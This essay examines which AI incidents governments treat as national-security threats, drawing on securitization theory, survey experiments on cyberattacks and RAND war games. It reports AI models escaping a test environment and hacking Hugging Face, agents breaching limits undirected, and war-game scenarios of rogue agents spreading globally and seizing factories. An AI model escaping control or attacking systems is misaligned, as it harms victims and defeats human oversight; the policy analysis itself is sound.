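# Which Kinds of AI Incident Are Treated as National-Security Threats

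## What a national-security framing is

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, or comes close enough to alarm the authorities. For example, a chatbot might give someone dangerous medical advice, a forged video of a candidate might spread before an election, or a software agent might break into another company's servers. Governments can leave such an event to the courts, or pass it to a safety regulator as they would a plane crash. They can also bring in the intelligence services, the armed forces and the officials who run sanctions and export controls. An incident has a national-security framing when governments use security agencies and exceptional powers to deal with it, whether or not anyone accuses a foreign state.

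In a rival-threat framing, which is narrower, officials present a competing state as the source of the incident or as the party that gains from it. In a shared-hazard framing, they treat the incident as a danger that all states and firms face and can reduce together, much as they treat industrial accidents.

Whether an AI incident is treated as a national-security threat is largely a matter of judgment. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that laws and policies are beginning to require AI incident reporting, but no operational criteria exist for deciding when an incident should move from national handling to international coordination.

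The judgments so far have followed no obvious pattern. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used its coding tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful intrusions. According to the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), the biggest response in Washington was a low-key congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No foreign state was involved, yet on 3 August the leaders of a House homeland-security subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the firm preserve its data. A foreign culprit clearly isn't sufficient for alarm, and it doesn't seem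 to be necessary either. The essay suggests that presentation may explain much of the difference, because the companies themselves stressed that the 2026 incidents mattered. This is one commentator's guess, and the cases differ in several other ways, including how autonomous the models were.

### Securitization theory

Political scientists have a theory of how issues become security issues, a process they call securitization. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* began by observing that people used the concept of security a great deal but reflected on it very little. The standard statement of the theory is *Security* (1998), in which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde offered a method for distinguishing securitization from ordinary politicization. Other scholars call this group the Copenhagen School.

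*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) describes the 1998 book's spectrum of public issues. At one end, the state is not involved in an issue and nobody debates it. In the middle, the issue is part of public policy, and governments make decisions about it and spend money on it. At the far end, officials stop debating it as a political question and deal with it quickly, in ways that may break normal legal and social rules.

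Securitization is the move to that far end, and it has four main parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, claims that something threatens a referent object, which is the thing that supposedly needs protection, such as the state, the economy or perhaps humanity. An audience has to accept the claim. The claim then permits an exceptional measure, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a ban that would otherwise need long argument. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition of securitization as a successful speech act through which a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat to an object it values, and which enables a call for urgent and exceptional measures.

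A speech act is an utterance that performs an action. The book's examples, given in an introduction to the theory by E-IR, an online publisher in international relations, are placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship. On this view, a minister changes an AI incident's status by declaring it a threat to the nation. E-IR's *Conceptualizing Security* quotes Wæver's later description of "securityness" as "a quality, not of threats but of their handling".

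Read strictly, this claim implies that nothing about an AI incident itself makes it a security matter, so a stolen model and a faulty one could equally be treated as security threats. The realist tradition in international relations holds roughly the opposite, that some things are objectively threatening and states respond to them. Neither extreme seems right for AI incidents. More plausibly, the facts of a case make some claims more persuasive than others but don't determine which one is accepted.

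The theory's critics have pushed it toward that middle position. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review two decades of argument in *‘Securitization’ revisited*. The most persistent complaint is that the Copenhagen School says an issue is securitized only when the audience accepts it as such, but says little about who the audience is or how to recognise acceptance. There may be several audiences at once. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support but still obtained a formal mandate from Parliament. This matters for AI policy because a handful of officials can sometimes impose an export control while most voters have no view of it.

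Scholars also disagree about whether calling something a security issue is enough to make it one, which would make the audience redundant, or whether the audience has to agree. Stritzel argues that these are two separate centres of gravity inside one theory, and *‘Securitization’ revisited* reports a similar criticism from Matt McDonald, who thinks the Copenhagen School will have to downplay one or the other. Balzacq builds his version on three assumptions: the audience is central, actors and their context depend on each other, and the *dispositif* has structuring force. The *dispositif* is roughly the standing arrangement of institutions, rules and tools through which people govern a problem. For example, a country with a large export-control bureaucracy will find it easy to use export controls, whatever anyone says in a speech.

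Balzacq's version is more useful here because it includes circumstances in the explanation. But it also counts metaphors, policy tools, emotions and context, so an analyst can use it to explain almost any outcome after the fact. An analyst can guard against this by recording the circumstances of an incident separately from the response to it, then checking whether the two are related. Vuori (2025) distinguishes scholars who study the causes of securitization from those who study its effects, and a study of incidents needs to cover both.

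### The precedent of cybersecurity

The Copenhagen School's 1998 book misjudged the effect of the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and critical infrastructure, dismissing them as an attempted securitization with "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum list what resulted from the attempt: President Clinton's commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, a prominent place for cybersecurity in the Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy in 2003, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia in 2008.

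They find three forms of securitization in the field. Hypersecuritization presents scenarios of instantaneous, cascading disaster, such as what American politicians called an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Everyday security practices draw on ordinary people's experiences, such as having a password stolen. In technification, people present a problem as one that only experts can solve, which takes it out of political argument and makes the experts' solution look neutral. All three carry over to AI fairly easily. A company technifies an AI's escape from its test environment when it describes the escape as a matter of misconfigured software. A senator who calls the same escape the first shot of a machine uprising is closer to hypersecuritization.

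The article makes two further points that apply to AI incidents. First, harm to a network or an individual gains political weight when someone connects it to a collective (the state, society, the nation or the economy). Second, computer scientists had recognised by the mid-1990s that danger can arise without an enemy. Hansen and Nissenbaum cite work from that period on "cyberspace safety", which concerned the hazards that computers' unpredictability creates for people. Security discourse without an adversary therefore predates the current generation of AI.

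### Two questions that people often merge

Whether security agencies take charge of an incident is separate from whether anyone blames a rival state for it, and all four combinations are possible. Commentators tend to conflate the two, as if calling something a national-security issue already meant accusing a foreign government.

Both answers were yes for the digital attacks on Estonia in 2007, which followed the government's removal of a Second World War memorial. Estonian officials blamed Russia, and NATO declared the protection of information systems a crucial part of its military transformation. GTG-1002 also led to accusations against a rival state, but according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, hardly anything exceptional followed. In their letter to OpenAI, the state attorneys general accused a domestic firm of lacking reasonable controls, and no security agency or rival was involved.

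People most often overlook the remaining combination, security powers without a foreign enemy. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a regime that does not depend on a hostile state. Developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, arguing that it poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate with extensive access to the model and order security improvements across the relevant companies. Ortega models this regime on those for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. On the estimates he cites, a reactor accident or a pathogen's escape from a laboratory could kill thousands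 of people or more with no adversary involved.

A national-security framing can also present a foreign rival either as the culprit that stole the model or launched the attack, or as a competitor that would gain if the affected country responded by restraining its own AI industry. People can make the second argument even when no foreign actor was involved. If a domestic company's AI agent harms domestic victims on servers in that country, someone can still argue that tighter rules would give China the lead.

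The two routes tend to lead to different policies. Identifying a culprit can lead to sanctions or retaliation, while pointing to a competitor gives governments a reason to leave their own industry alone or speed it up. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues against the second response. It says that lowering safety thresholds to adopt AI faster may weaken the US military against China, because adversaries can exploit unreliable systems in defence infrastructure. Rivalry with China can therefore also be a reason for stricter standards. People's conclusions depend on whether they think safety reduces capability or is part of it.

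### What official language about AI looks like

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tested how far these categories fit American discourse. They assembled 25 speech acts, meaning official documents and public statements from US government bodies, scientific and technical organisations or experts, and the press. They coded the texts in Atlas.ti, a program for labelling passages, using 30 codes drawn partly from the theory and partly from a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

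The government texts use two kinds of argument. Writers using a threat logic name an antagonist, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. Those using a risk logic describe diffuse future harms and justify precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. In this corpus, at least, writers who feared an enemy asked for different measures from those who feared a catastrophe. The code "adversary" occurred together with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while "catastrophic" occurred with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization".

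Individual documents show a similar split. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20.32 percent of all codings and militarization for 1.60 percent. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3.34 percent and militarization for 10.67 percent. That report also referred to China 696 times. Scientific groups mostly treated humanity as the thing to protect, a framing known as macrosecuritization. A few texts used neither kind of security grammar.

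The paper traces the threat logic to perceived geopolitical competition and the mandates of defence institutions. It argues that the risk logic grows where administrative bodies already have regulatory tools and treat a new danger as routine work. It does not conclude that a national-security framing always damages cooperation. A state that makes its AI developers block help with biological weapons also makes its neighbours safer, even if it acts only to protect itself. A measure aimed at a rival can have the same effect, since securing models against Chinese theft also keeps them from terrorists. But if governments care most about winning a race, the paper predicts less caution, fewer agreements and, at the extreme, a temptation to strike a rival's data centres first. The effect on cooperation therefore depends more on how a government defines the danger than on whether it uses the word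 "security".

I would not put much weight on the causal part of this — the evidence cannot carry it.

The executive order and the commission's report come from different institutions, years and administrations, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the contrast between Trump-era and Biden-era texts inconclusive. They chose government documents that explicitly discussed security, risk or emerging threats, so the corpus provides little evidence of how often officials discuss AI in other terms. They use only CNN and *The New York Times* to represent the whole press. Counting words in a speech can show what the speaker tried to do but not whether any audience accepted it, which is a limit of discourse analysis in general. Most of the texts also concern AI in general, and officials may talk quite differently in the week after an incident shuts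 down a hospital's systems.

### Describing an incident and the response to it

Five features of an incident plausibly affect its framing: who acted, where the model was made, which capability was involved, who was harmed, and how certain the attribution is. Four measures describe the response: the lead agency, the legal instrument, the party blamed, and the action demanded.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and operators did not intend. US agencies now use "control incident" for significant cases in which a capable agent breaches its limits without being directed to. Ortega makes a similar distinction between malicious actors and loss of control, and notes that a misaligned system could itself launch a cyberattack, so it may not be possible to tell misuse from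 misalignment by the damage alone. Provenance is the country and company in which a model was made. Attribution is a public or official judgment about who is responsible, and it can be uncertain, late or wrong.

In an invented example that illustrates the scheme, a network serving twelve hospitals fails for three days, ambulances turn back, and two patients die. In every version, an AI system broke into the network's control software, and investigators are confident about the cause. The response rows are guesses about which responses would be easiest to argue for.

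| | Criminal | Foreign service | Domestic AI agent | Foreign-made model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A ransom gang | A rival's intelligence officers | A maintenance agent, undirected | The same kind of agent, undirected |
| Where the model was made | At home | At home | At home | In the rival country |
| Capability | Network intrusion | Network intrusion | Network intrusion | Network intrusion |
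| Who was harmed | Patients | Patients | Patients | Patients |
| Attribution | Confident | Confident | Confident | Confident |
| Lead agency | Police | Intelligence and foreign ministry | Safety regulator | Trade or security ministry |
| Legal instrument | Criminal law | Sanctions | Liability and safety law | Procurement ban |
| Party blamed | The gang | The rival state | Developer and operator | The maker, perhaps its government |
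| Action demanded | Arrests | Retaliation | Testing or a pause | Removal of the rival's models |

The table contains two pairs of incidents, and the incidents in each pair differ in only one feature. For the criminal and the foreign service, that feature is the actor, and for the domestic agent and the foreign-made model, it is where the model was made. The second pair is more revealing, because the model's origin lets politicians name a foreign party even though nobody in the rival country did anything. The competitor argument can be made in every column. For example, if the regulator proposes a pause after the domestic agent's failure, the developer can answer that the rival will not pause.

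Real cases are messier, especially when it comes to establishing who was responsible. The four versions look identical on the first morning, and a minister who names a culprit that day may find it hard to retract the accusation if the forensic report later contradicts it.

### An existing attempt at coding

The closest thing to a working system of this kind is the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *How is AI harming us?*). The Initiative's *NatSec Incident View* adds a national-security assessment of each incident. The update note *Incident Tracker* (2025) lists five categories of impact: physical security and critical infrastructure; information warfare and intelligence security; sovereignty and government functions; economic and technological security; and societal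 stability and human rights. The tracker also classifies each threat by novelty, imminence and autonomy. Under the Initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework*, it grades the impact on the main target country and lists other nations affected.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact* page reports that incidents rated high overall (4 or more) rose from 10 in 2023 to 29 in 2024. It attributes the large majority of incidents to AI systems under human control, and finds that the number involving fully autonomous systems has fallen each year since 2022. These figures predate the containment failures of 2026. They also come from voluntary reports, so the rise may partly reflect more reporting.

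No one has published a check of the national-security scores themselves either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents, but it covered five other classifications. Even on the severity of harm, which is unlikely to be harder to judge than national-security impact, the experts agreed only modestly, with a score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

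The tracker has a separate classification, described by the AI Incident Database, that records whether a human or an AI was responsible and whether the harm was intentional. This partly separates misuse from misalignment. But the national-security view grades an incident's impact, and it does not record which party a government blamed, which agency took the case or which law that agency used. An incident can score high on all five kinds of impact and still be handled by a safety regulator.

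## Survey experiments on attackers, harm and retaliation

Political scientists can write pairs of incidents that differ in only one feature, like the invented hospital failures, and show them to members of the public. Real incidents almost never come in such pairs. Experiments on cyberattacks published between 2017 and 2024 varied much the same features that matter for AI incidents: who attacked, how much harm followed, and how certain the attacker's identity was.

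In a vignette experiment, researchers write two or more versions of a short account of an incident and randomly assign each respondent to read one. For example, people might die in one version and lose money in another. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in politics, age and temperament, so any difference in their answers comes from the difference between the versions or from chance.

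A conjoint experiment can handle more features at once. Software builds each scenario by picking a random value for every attribute, and each respondent judges several scenarios. Researchers then calculate the average marginal component effect, which is how much the chance of a given answer changes, on average, when one value replaces a baseline value and the other attributes keep varying. *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer 2023) used seven attackers, five methods, four motives, five outcomes and five targets, which makes 3,500 combinations, and excluded the 280 in which an attack on a database caused an explosion. The average gives a lone hacker who blows up part of a military facility as much weight as a foreign state that steals data, however rare the first may be in reality.

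Most of these experiments measure support for retaliation, such as sanctions or missile strikes. This is narrower than a national-security framing, since respondents already know from the scenario that somebody attacked. The cyberterrorism study instead measures what people would call the incident, which is closer to the audience acceptance that critics of securitization theory found hard to specify.

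### Deaths, money and the kind of weapon

*Warring from the virtual to the real* (Kreps and Das, 2017) surveyed 2,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about a Russian cyberattack on the United States that either drained money from several banks or killed Americans by causing meltdowns at nuclear power plants. The survey also varied the scale of the losses, how confident intelligence officials were that Russia was involved, and whether their assessment had bipartisan support.

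Deaths raised support for airstrikes by about 32 percent, far more than any other feature did. They made no difference to support for sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack, so deaths seem to affect how severe a response people will support more than whether they want one. Moving from the smaller attack to the larger one (from $3 billion stolen to $30 billion, or from hundreds of deaths to thousands) added only about 4 percent, just short of statistical significance. Kreps and Das concede that the two scenarios differ in kind. A nuclear meltdown is frightening for reasons besides the number of people it kills, so 32 percent is probably too high an estimate for deaths alone.

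*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by keeping the target the same. Of the 2,028 people in the full sample, 1,848 took part in the main experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Four groups watched professionally made television news reports about a terrorist attack on a railway. Either a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten, or the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. In each case the attackers used either cyber or conventional means. A fifth group saw no report. Everyone then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6.

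Support for retaliation was as high after a lethal cyberattack as after a lethal conventional one. It was lowest after the non-lethal cyberattack, by about 0.4 points. This effect is modest, because each step to the right on a seven-point political scale went with an increase of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The effect came from the British and Israeli respondents. Support in the American sample did not vary by type of attack, which makes the result hard to use for predicting reactions in Washington.

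Shandler and colleagues conclude that only lethal cyberterrorism triggers strong support for retaliation, but the fifth group, who had seen no report, wanted retaliation as much as people who had watched one about deaths. In a follow-up, 737 respondents asked about an attack they knew nothing about imagined one with many casualties, which suggests why. It may be just as accurate to say that learning nobody had died reduced people's support for retaliation. In the first hours of an AI incident, before officials have announced much, the public may be in roughly the same position as the fifth group.

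The same experiment tested which emotion links an attack to a desire for revenge. One regression estimated how much the news reports raised anger, and another how much anger raised support for strikes among people in the same experimental group. Combining them gave an estimated effect through anger of 0.100 points for cyberterrorism and 0.109 for conventional terrorism. Anxiety and perceived threat did not play the same role. Because the researchers could randomly assign the reports but not the anger, some unmeasured trait might cause both anger and hawkishness, although their sensitivity test suggests that its influence would have to be implausibly strong to explain the result.

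Other experiments cast doubt on a threshold at the first death. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, a conjoint experiment, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but will escalate as casualties and economic damage mount. They describe a continuum with no clear dividing line. According to *Ladder Theory*, Inkstick Media's press account of the work, respondents thought that billions of dollars of damage warranted the same retaliation as several deaths. *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) reports no evidence that an attack's material effects drive the response, since support for retaliation was high whatever the scale.

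The experiments may disagree partly because they compare different things. Kreps and Das found a large effect when they changed the kind of harm and almost none when they made the harm about ten times bigger. If people respond to the kind of harm but barely to its size, an experiment that mainly varied size would find little effect.

The weapon also affects support for retaliation, though perhaps only below a certain level of harm. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites Kreps and Schneider's 2019 finding that people were less willing to retaliate after a cyber operation than after a kinetic one (an attack with physical force) that had the same effects. It also cites work by Tomz and colleagues in which the public preferred restraint after electoral interference. Marks's 2019 *Washington Post* article, *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, quotes Schneider's view that cyberattacks are,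 if anything, less escalatory than other attacks. Shandler and colleagues found no such difference in support for retaliation once people had died. If the pattern holds for AI, there will be much less support for using force after an agent steals data from a company than after one derails a train, even if the two acts are equally sophisticated.

### Whether it matters that the attacker is foreign

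Leal and Musgrave found that the dynamics of public judgment about domestic and international cyberattacks are "broadly similar", which is evidence against the natural assumption that an attack from abroad alarms people more than the same attack from home. People may even judge domestic attackers more harshly. Inkstick Media quotes Leal and Musgrave as writing that pressure for harsher responses rises with severity, "especially if the aggressor is a US citizen".

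This finding is important but limited. "Similar dynamics" most naturally means that deaths and damage push opinion in the same direction in both cases, which could be true even if opinion starts from different points. Harshness also differs from framing. People may be equally furious with a domestic hacker and a foreign one, yet want a prosecutor to handle the first and the armed forces the second. In the terms of the hospital table, the experiment provides evidence about the severity of the action demanded, but much less about the lead agency.

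Respondents supported harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals or civilian hackers. Hostile state agencies are nearly always foreign, so some of the apparent reaction to foreign attackers may be a reaction to states or organised groups.

The category "foreign" also includes both allies and rivals. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 US respondents to choose between hypothetical attacks that differed in the suspected country and in how certain the government was. In one typical pairing, intelligence sources were 70 percent sure that China was behind one attack and 40 percent sure that the United Kingdom was behind the other. At equal certainty, people leaned more toward retaliation when the suspect was China than when it was the United Kingdom. The difference between allies and rivals mattered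 more to Republicans than to Democrats. Both countries are foreign to Americans, so something else must explain the effect, presumably what people already believe about each country.

The cyberterrorism study's finding on state involvement is in the same direction. Its 3,036 respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel made 21,238 judgments about whether a scenario was cyberterrorism. The main estimates were as follows.

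| Feature of the scenario | Baseline | Change in the chance of the label, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown attacker | Foreign country | −8.7 |
| Individual hacker | Foreign country | −7.3 |
| Unaffiliated group of hackers | Foreign country | −4.1 |
| Unknown motive | Revenge | −3.1 |
| Aim of changing government policy | Revenge | +4.2 |
| Aim of overthrowing the government | Revenge | +6.7 |
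| Minor explosion | No casualties or damage | +3.5 |
| Major explosion | No casualties or damage | +5.4 |
| Sensitive data stolen and published | No casualties or damage | +9.0 |
| Shopping mall as the target | Military facility | −9.6 |

Respondents were more willing to apply the label to hackers with ties to a foreign government than to unaffiliated ones, even without proof that the government had given an order. This suggests that, for AI incidents, a loose connection to a rival state could have much of the effect of a formal accusation.

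The strangest result in the table is that people were more willing to use the word "cyberterrorism" for a leak of stolen data than for a major explosion. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer suggest that years of news about foreign hackers and elections may explain this. The result shows that people can apply a security label to an incident that causes no physical damage, and that the features that lead them to use the label differ somewhat from those that make them want airstrikes. It doesn't show that people think leaks are worse than deaths, because none of the outcomes mentioned a death.

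Answers were also very similar across the three countries. American and Israeli respondents differed significantly on only 4 of the 26 values. One of these was the individual hacker, whom Americans were less likely to associate with terrorism.

### Certainty, and who supplies it

Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), an account of the study by Jardine and colleagues, reports that the public will back a government only once it is about 60 percent certain who carried out an attack, though this threshold varies with the suspect's identity. In *Responding to uncertainty*, the certainty and timing of attribution mattered more than the means of attack or its effects.

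Kreps and Das, by contrast, found that certainty had no appreciable effect, probably because they expressed it in words. Their scenarios described Russia as "probably" or "almost certainly" involved, and Kreps and Das suspect that respondents couldn't tell these phrases apart, or that the information about bipartisan support outweighed them. Jardine and colleagues used percentages, which are easier to compare. Officials nearly always hedge in words when they name a culprit, so their announcements are more like Kreps and Das's scenarios. People may have a threshold near 60 percent and still be unable to tell whether a particular statement meets it.

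Agreement between the parties had a smaller but broader effect than deaths, raising support for sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and airstrikes by about 6 percent each. Respondents' own party mattered surprisingly little. Although Democrats were more hostile to Russia than Republicans, 33 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans supported airstrikes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Democrats were somewhat more supportive of sanctions.

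Partisan disagreement about who carried out an attack may partly reflect survey respondents supporting their party rather than sincerely disagreeing about the evidence. Leal and Musgrave (2022) call this cheerleading, and *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* reports two experiments on how Americans judge attributions. In the first, Democrats and Republicans reacted alike when independent observers endorsed an attribution, but Democrats seemed to answer strategically when agreeing would have meant endorsing a proposal by President Trump. In the second, both sides responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies.

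AI incidents are unusual because the first attribution often comes from a developer, as it did with GTG-1002. The developer has technical knowledge that outsiders lack, but it also has a commercial and reputational stake in how the incident is described. The public may therefore not trust it as much as Leal and Musgrave's respondents trusted independent experts.

### From hackers to AI systems

The respondents in these experiments are members of the public, mostly from online panels, and they face no consequences if a hypothetical missile strike goes badly. Even so, several of Kreps and Das's respondents wrote that they worried about escalation with a nuclear power. Supporting a strike in a survey is still different from ordering one, and officials also have classified information, lawyers and allies to consider.

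Kreps and Das argue that public opinion matters more than usual in this area, because leaders who disagree may follow it to settle on a decision. The argument also applies to AI, where rules are new and experts are divided, but it fits highly visible decisions better than obscure ones such as export controls.

Washington responded more strongly to the Hugging Face intrusion than to GTG-1002, which also shows that public appetite for retaliation may explain little. Neither incident was known to have killed anyone, so these experiments would lead us to expect limited support for force in both cases and, if there were a difference, more alarm about GTG-1002, the Chinese operation. Perhaps demand for oversight of a domestic company depends on different factors than demand for revenge, and a scale that runs from sanctions to missiles cannot measure it.

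More fundamentally, none of these experiments included an attacker with no human behind it. The closest was the "unknown actor", which still implies a person or group that has not been identified. After a control incident, investigators may know which system caused the damage and still find no person who intended it.

People could plausibly react to an AI accident in two ways. Respondents were less likely to call an attack terrorism when the motive was unknown, so the absence of any motive might push them further toward seeing an accident. But in the railway experiment, people got angry and supported strikes even though the cyberattackers were unidentified. Shandler and colleagues explain this with earlier research on displaced aggression, in which angry people favour punishing third parties who merely resemble the offender. After an AI accident, people might direct that anger at the developer,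 the whole industry, or a rival country that makes similar systems.

People can also mistake an accident for an attack. Georgia Tech's article describes an incident at a Florida water plant that the press reported as a major cyberattack but that turned out to be an employee's mistake.

Evidence about hackers can't show which guess is right, but a conjoint experiment could test them fairly cheaply. Researchers would add an undirected AI agent to the list of attackers and vary the model's country of origin as a separate attribute. The response options would have to include mandatory testing, a pause in development and a ban on foreign models, since missile strikes make little sense against a malfunctioning program. Half of the respondents could also read a warning that restraint would let China take the lead. The cyberattack experiments don't test this argument because they present foreign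 states only as suspects, not as competitors who would gain from a domestic slowdown.

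## War games that vary the source of an AI crisis

War games can include the attacker that the survey experiments left out, an AI system acting without human direction. Players take the roles of decision-makers and discuss how to respond to an invented crisis, so the designers can give it any cause they choose. RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, runs a series of these games called "Day After AGI". By one common definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do every intellectual task a human can.

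*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format of these games. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on the crisis and they discuss what the president should do. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

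Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and pick out the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities that players wished they had, and the plans, or playbooks, that they wished already existed. The findings are therefore the analysts' interpretation of long discussions. Players don't vote or fill in a scale, and the results are often no more exact than "participants in all exercises."

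### One attack and three suspects

Four groups played Robot Insurgency over two months from spring 2025. The scenario began with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

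Every group argued about the culprit. Smith and colleagues summarise the issue as "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC Involvement?", where PRC is the People's Republic of China. The players' answers led them to three different plans:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
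- If terrorists had done it, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

RAND calls these responses mutually incompatible because the United States can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for deep cooperation on network security. But whether China was the culprit mattered most, since the plans for terrorists and for a rogue agent don't conflict with each other. Both would benefit from Chinese help.

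Players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures would allow time for an investigation. But players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses.

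The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, so nobody knew their goals. All four groups now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted the two governments to set up a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI before a crisis, so that both would already be familiar with the threat.

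The players also proposed ways to attack the agents, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Some suggested that the government write rules of engagement for such an enemy. Players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter that. They therefore saw China as both a necessary partner and a possible opportunist. People can evidently treat an AI incident as a national-security threat while also seeing it as a hazard they share with another state.

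Players agreed less about what ordinary people should do. In the two exercises where they discussed public messaging, some thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Robot Insurgency comes closest of RAND's scenarios to a matched comparison, but falls short of one. The culprit revealed in the second turn was the same in every run, so no group had to act on a confirmed Chinese attack. The plan for China is therefore only what players said they would do, before anyone had to order it. The crisis also became much worse in that same turn, so the scale of the disaster may account for some of the players' willingness to cooperate.

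### When China is the starting point

Cyber Surprise centres on a similar mystery, but the players hear about a Chinese AI system first. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, the scenario starts when American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, a system that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws. Chinese networks that American agencies had been able to enter for years suddenly start to close.

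Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points toward Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state may have launched the attacks, an AI may have escaped its operators' control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

Across six runs in 2025, many players argued for aggressive countermeasures. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system, or using any remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several thought in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms, because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power more than a temporary setback.

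This is surprising if incidents become security threats because of the harm they do. In the opening event, China fixes its own software and nobody is hurt, but the United States loses an intelligence advantage. The players' reasons for sabotage seem to have had more to do with losing that advantage than with the damage to American banks.

In both this game and Robot Insurgency, players face unexplained attacks that might come from an AI that has escaped human control. If LING MAO had escaped, China would probably be the best source of information about how to stop it, and sabotaging Chinese systems might destroy the means of doing so. The article mentions coordination with allies but no approach to Beijing. It is a short second-hand account, so some players may well have suggested one. Still, learning first about a rival's breakthrough seems to have made it harder for players to take the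 possibility of an accident seriously.

RAND's analysts do take that possibility seriously. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, and Cyber Surprise is one of its scenarios.

The Two Moonshots scenario also starts with China, but does not involve an attack. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for direct government support.

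Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and they saw opportunities to give those companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed mainly about what the United States should fear. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an entente with China.

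Players here all faced the same rival and still disagreed about what to do, so China's involvement alone doesn't determine the response. Their beliefs about AI also mattered. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a durable advantage wanted more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass normal government procedure. That belief gives them a strong reason to take risks, while someone who expects AGI to endanger everyone has much less reason to want to reach it first.

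### An accident that others want to copy

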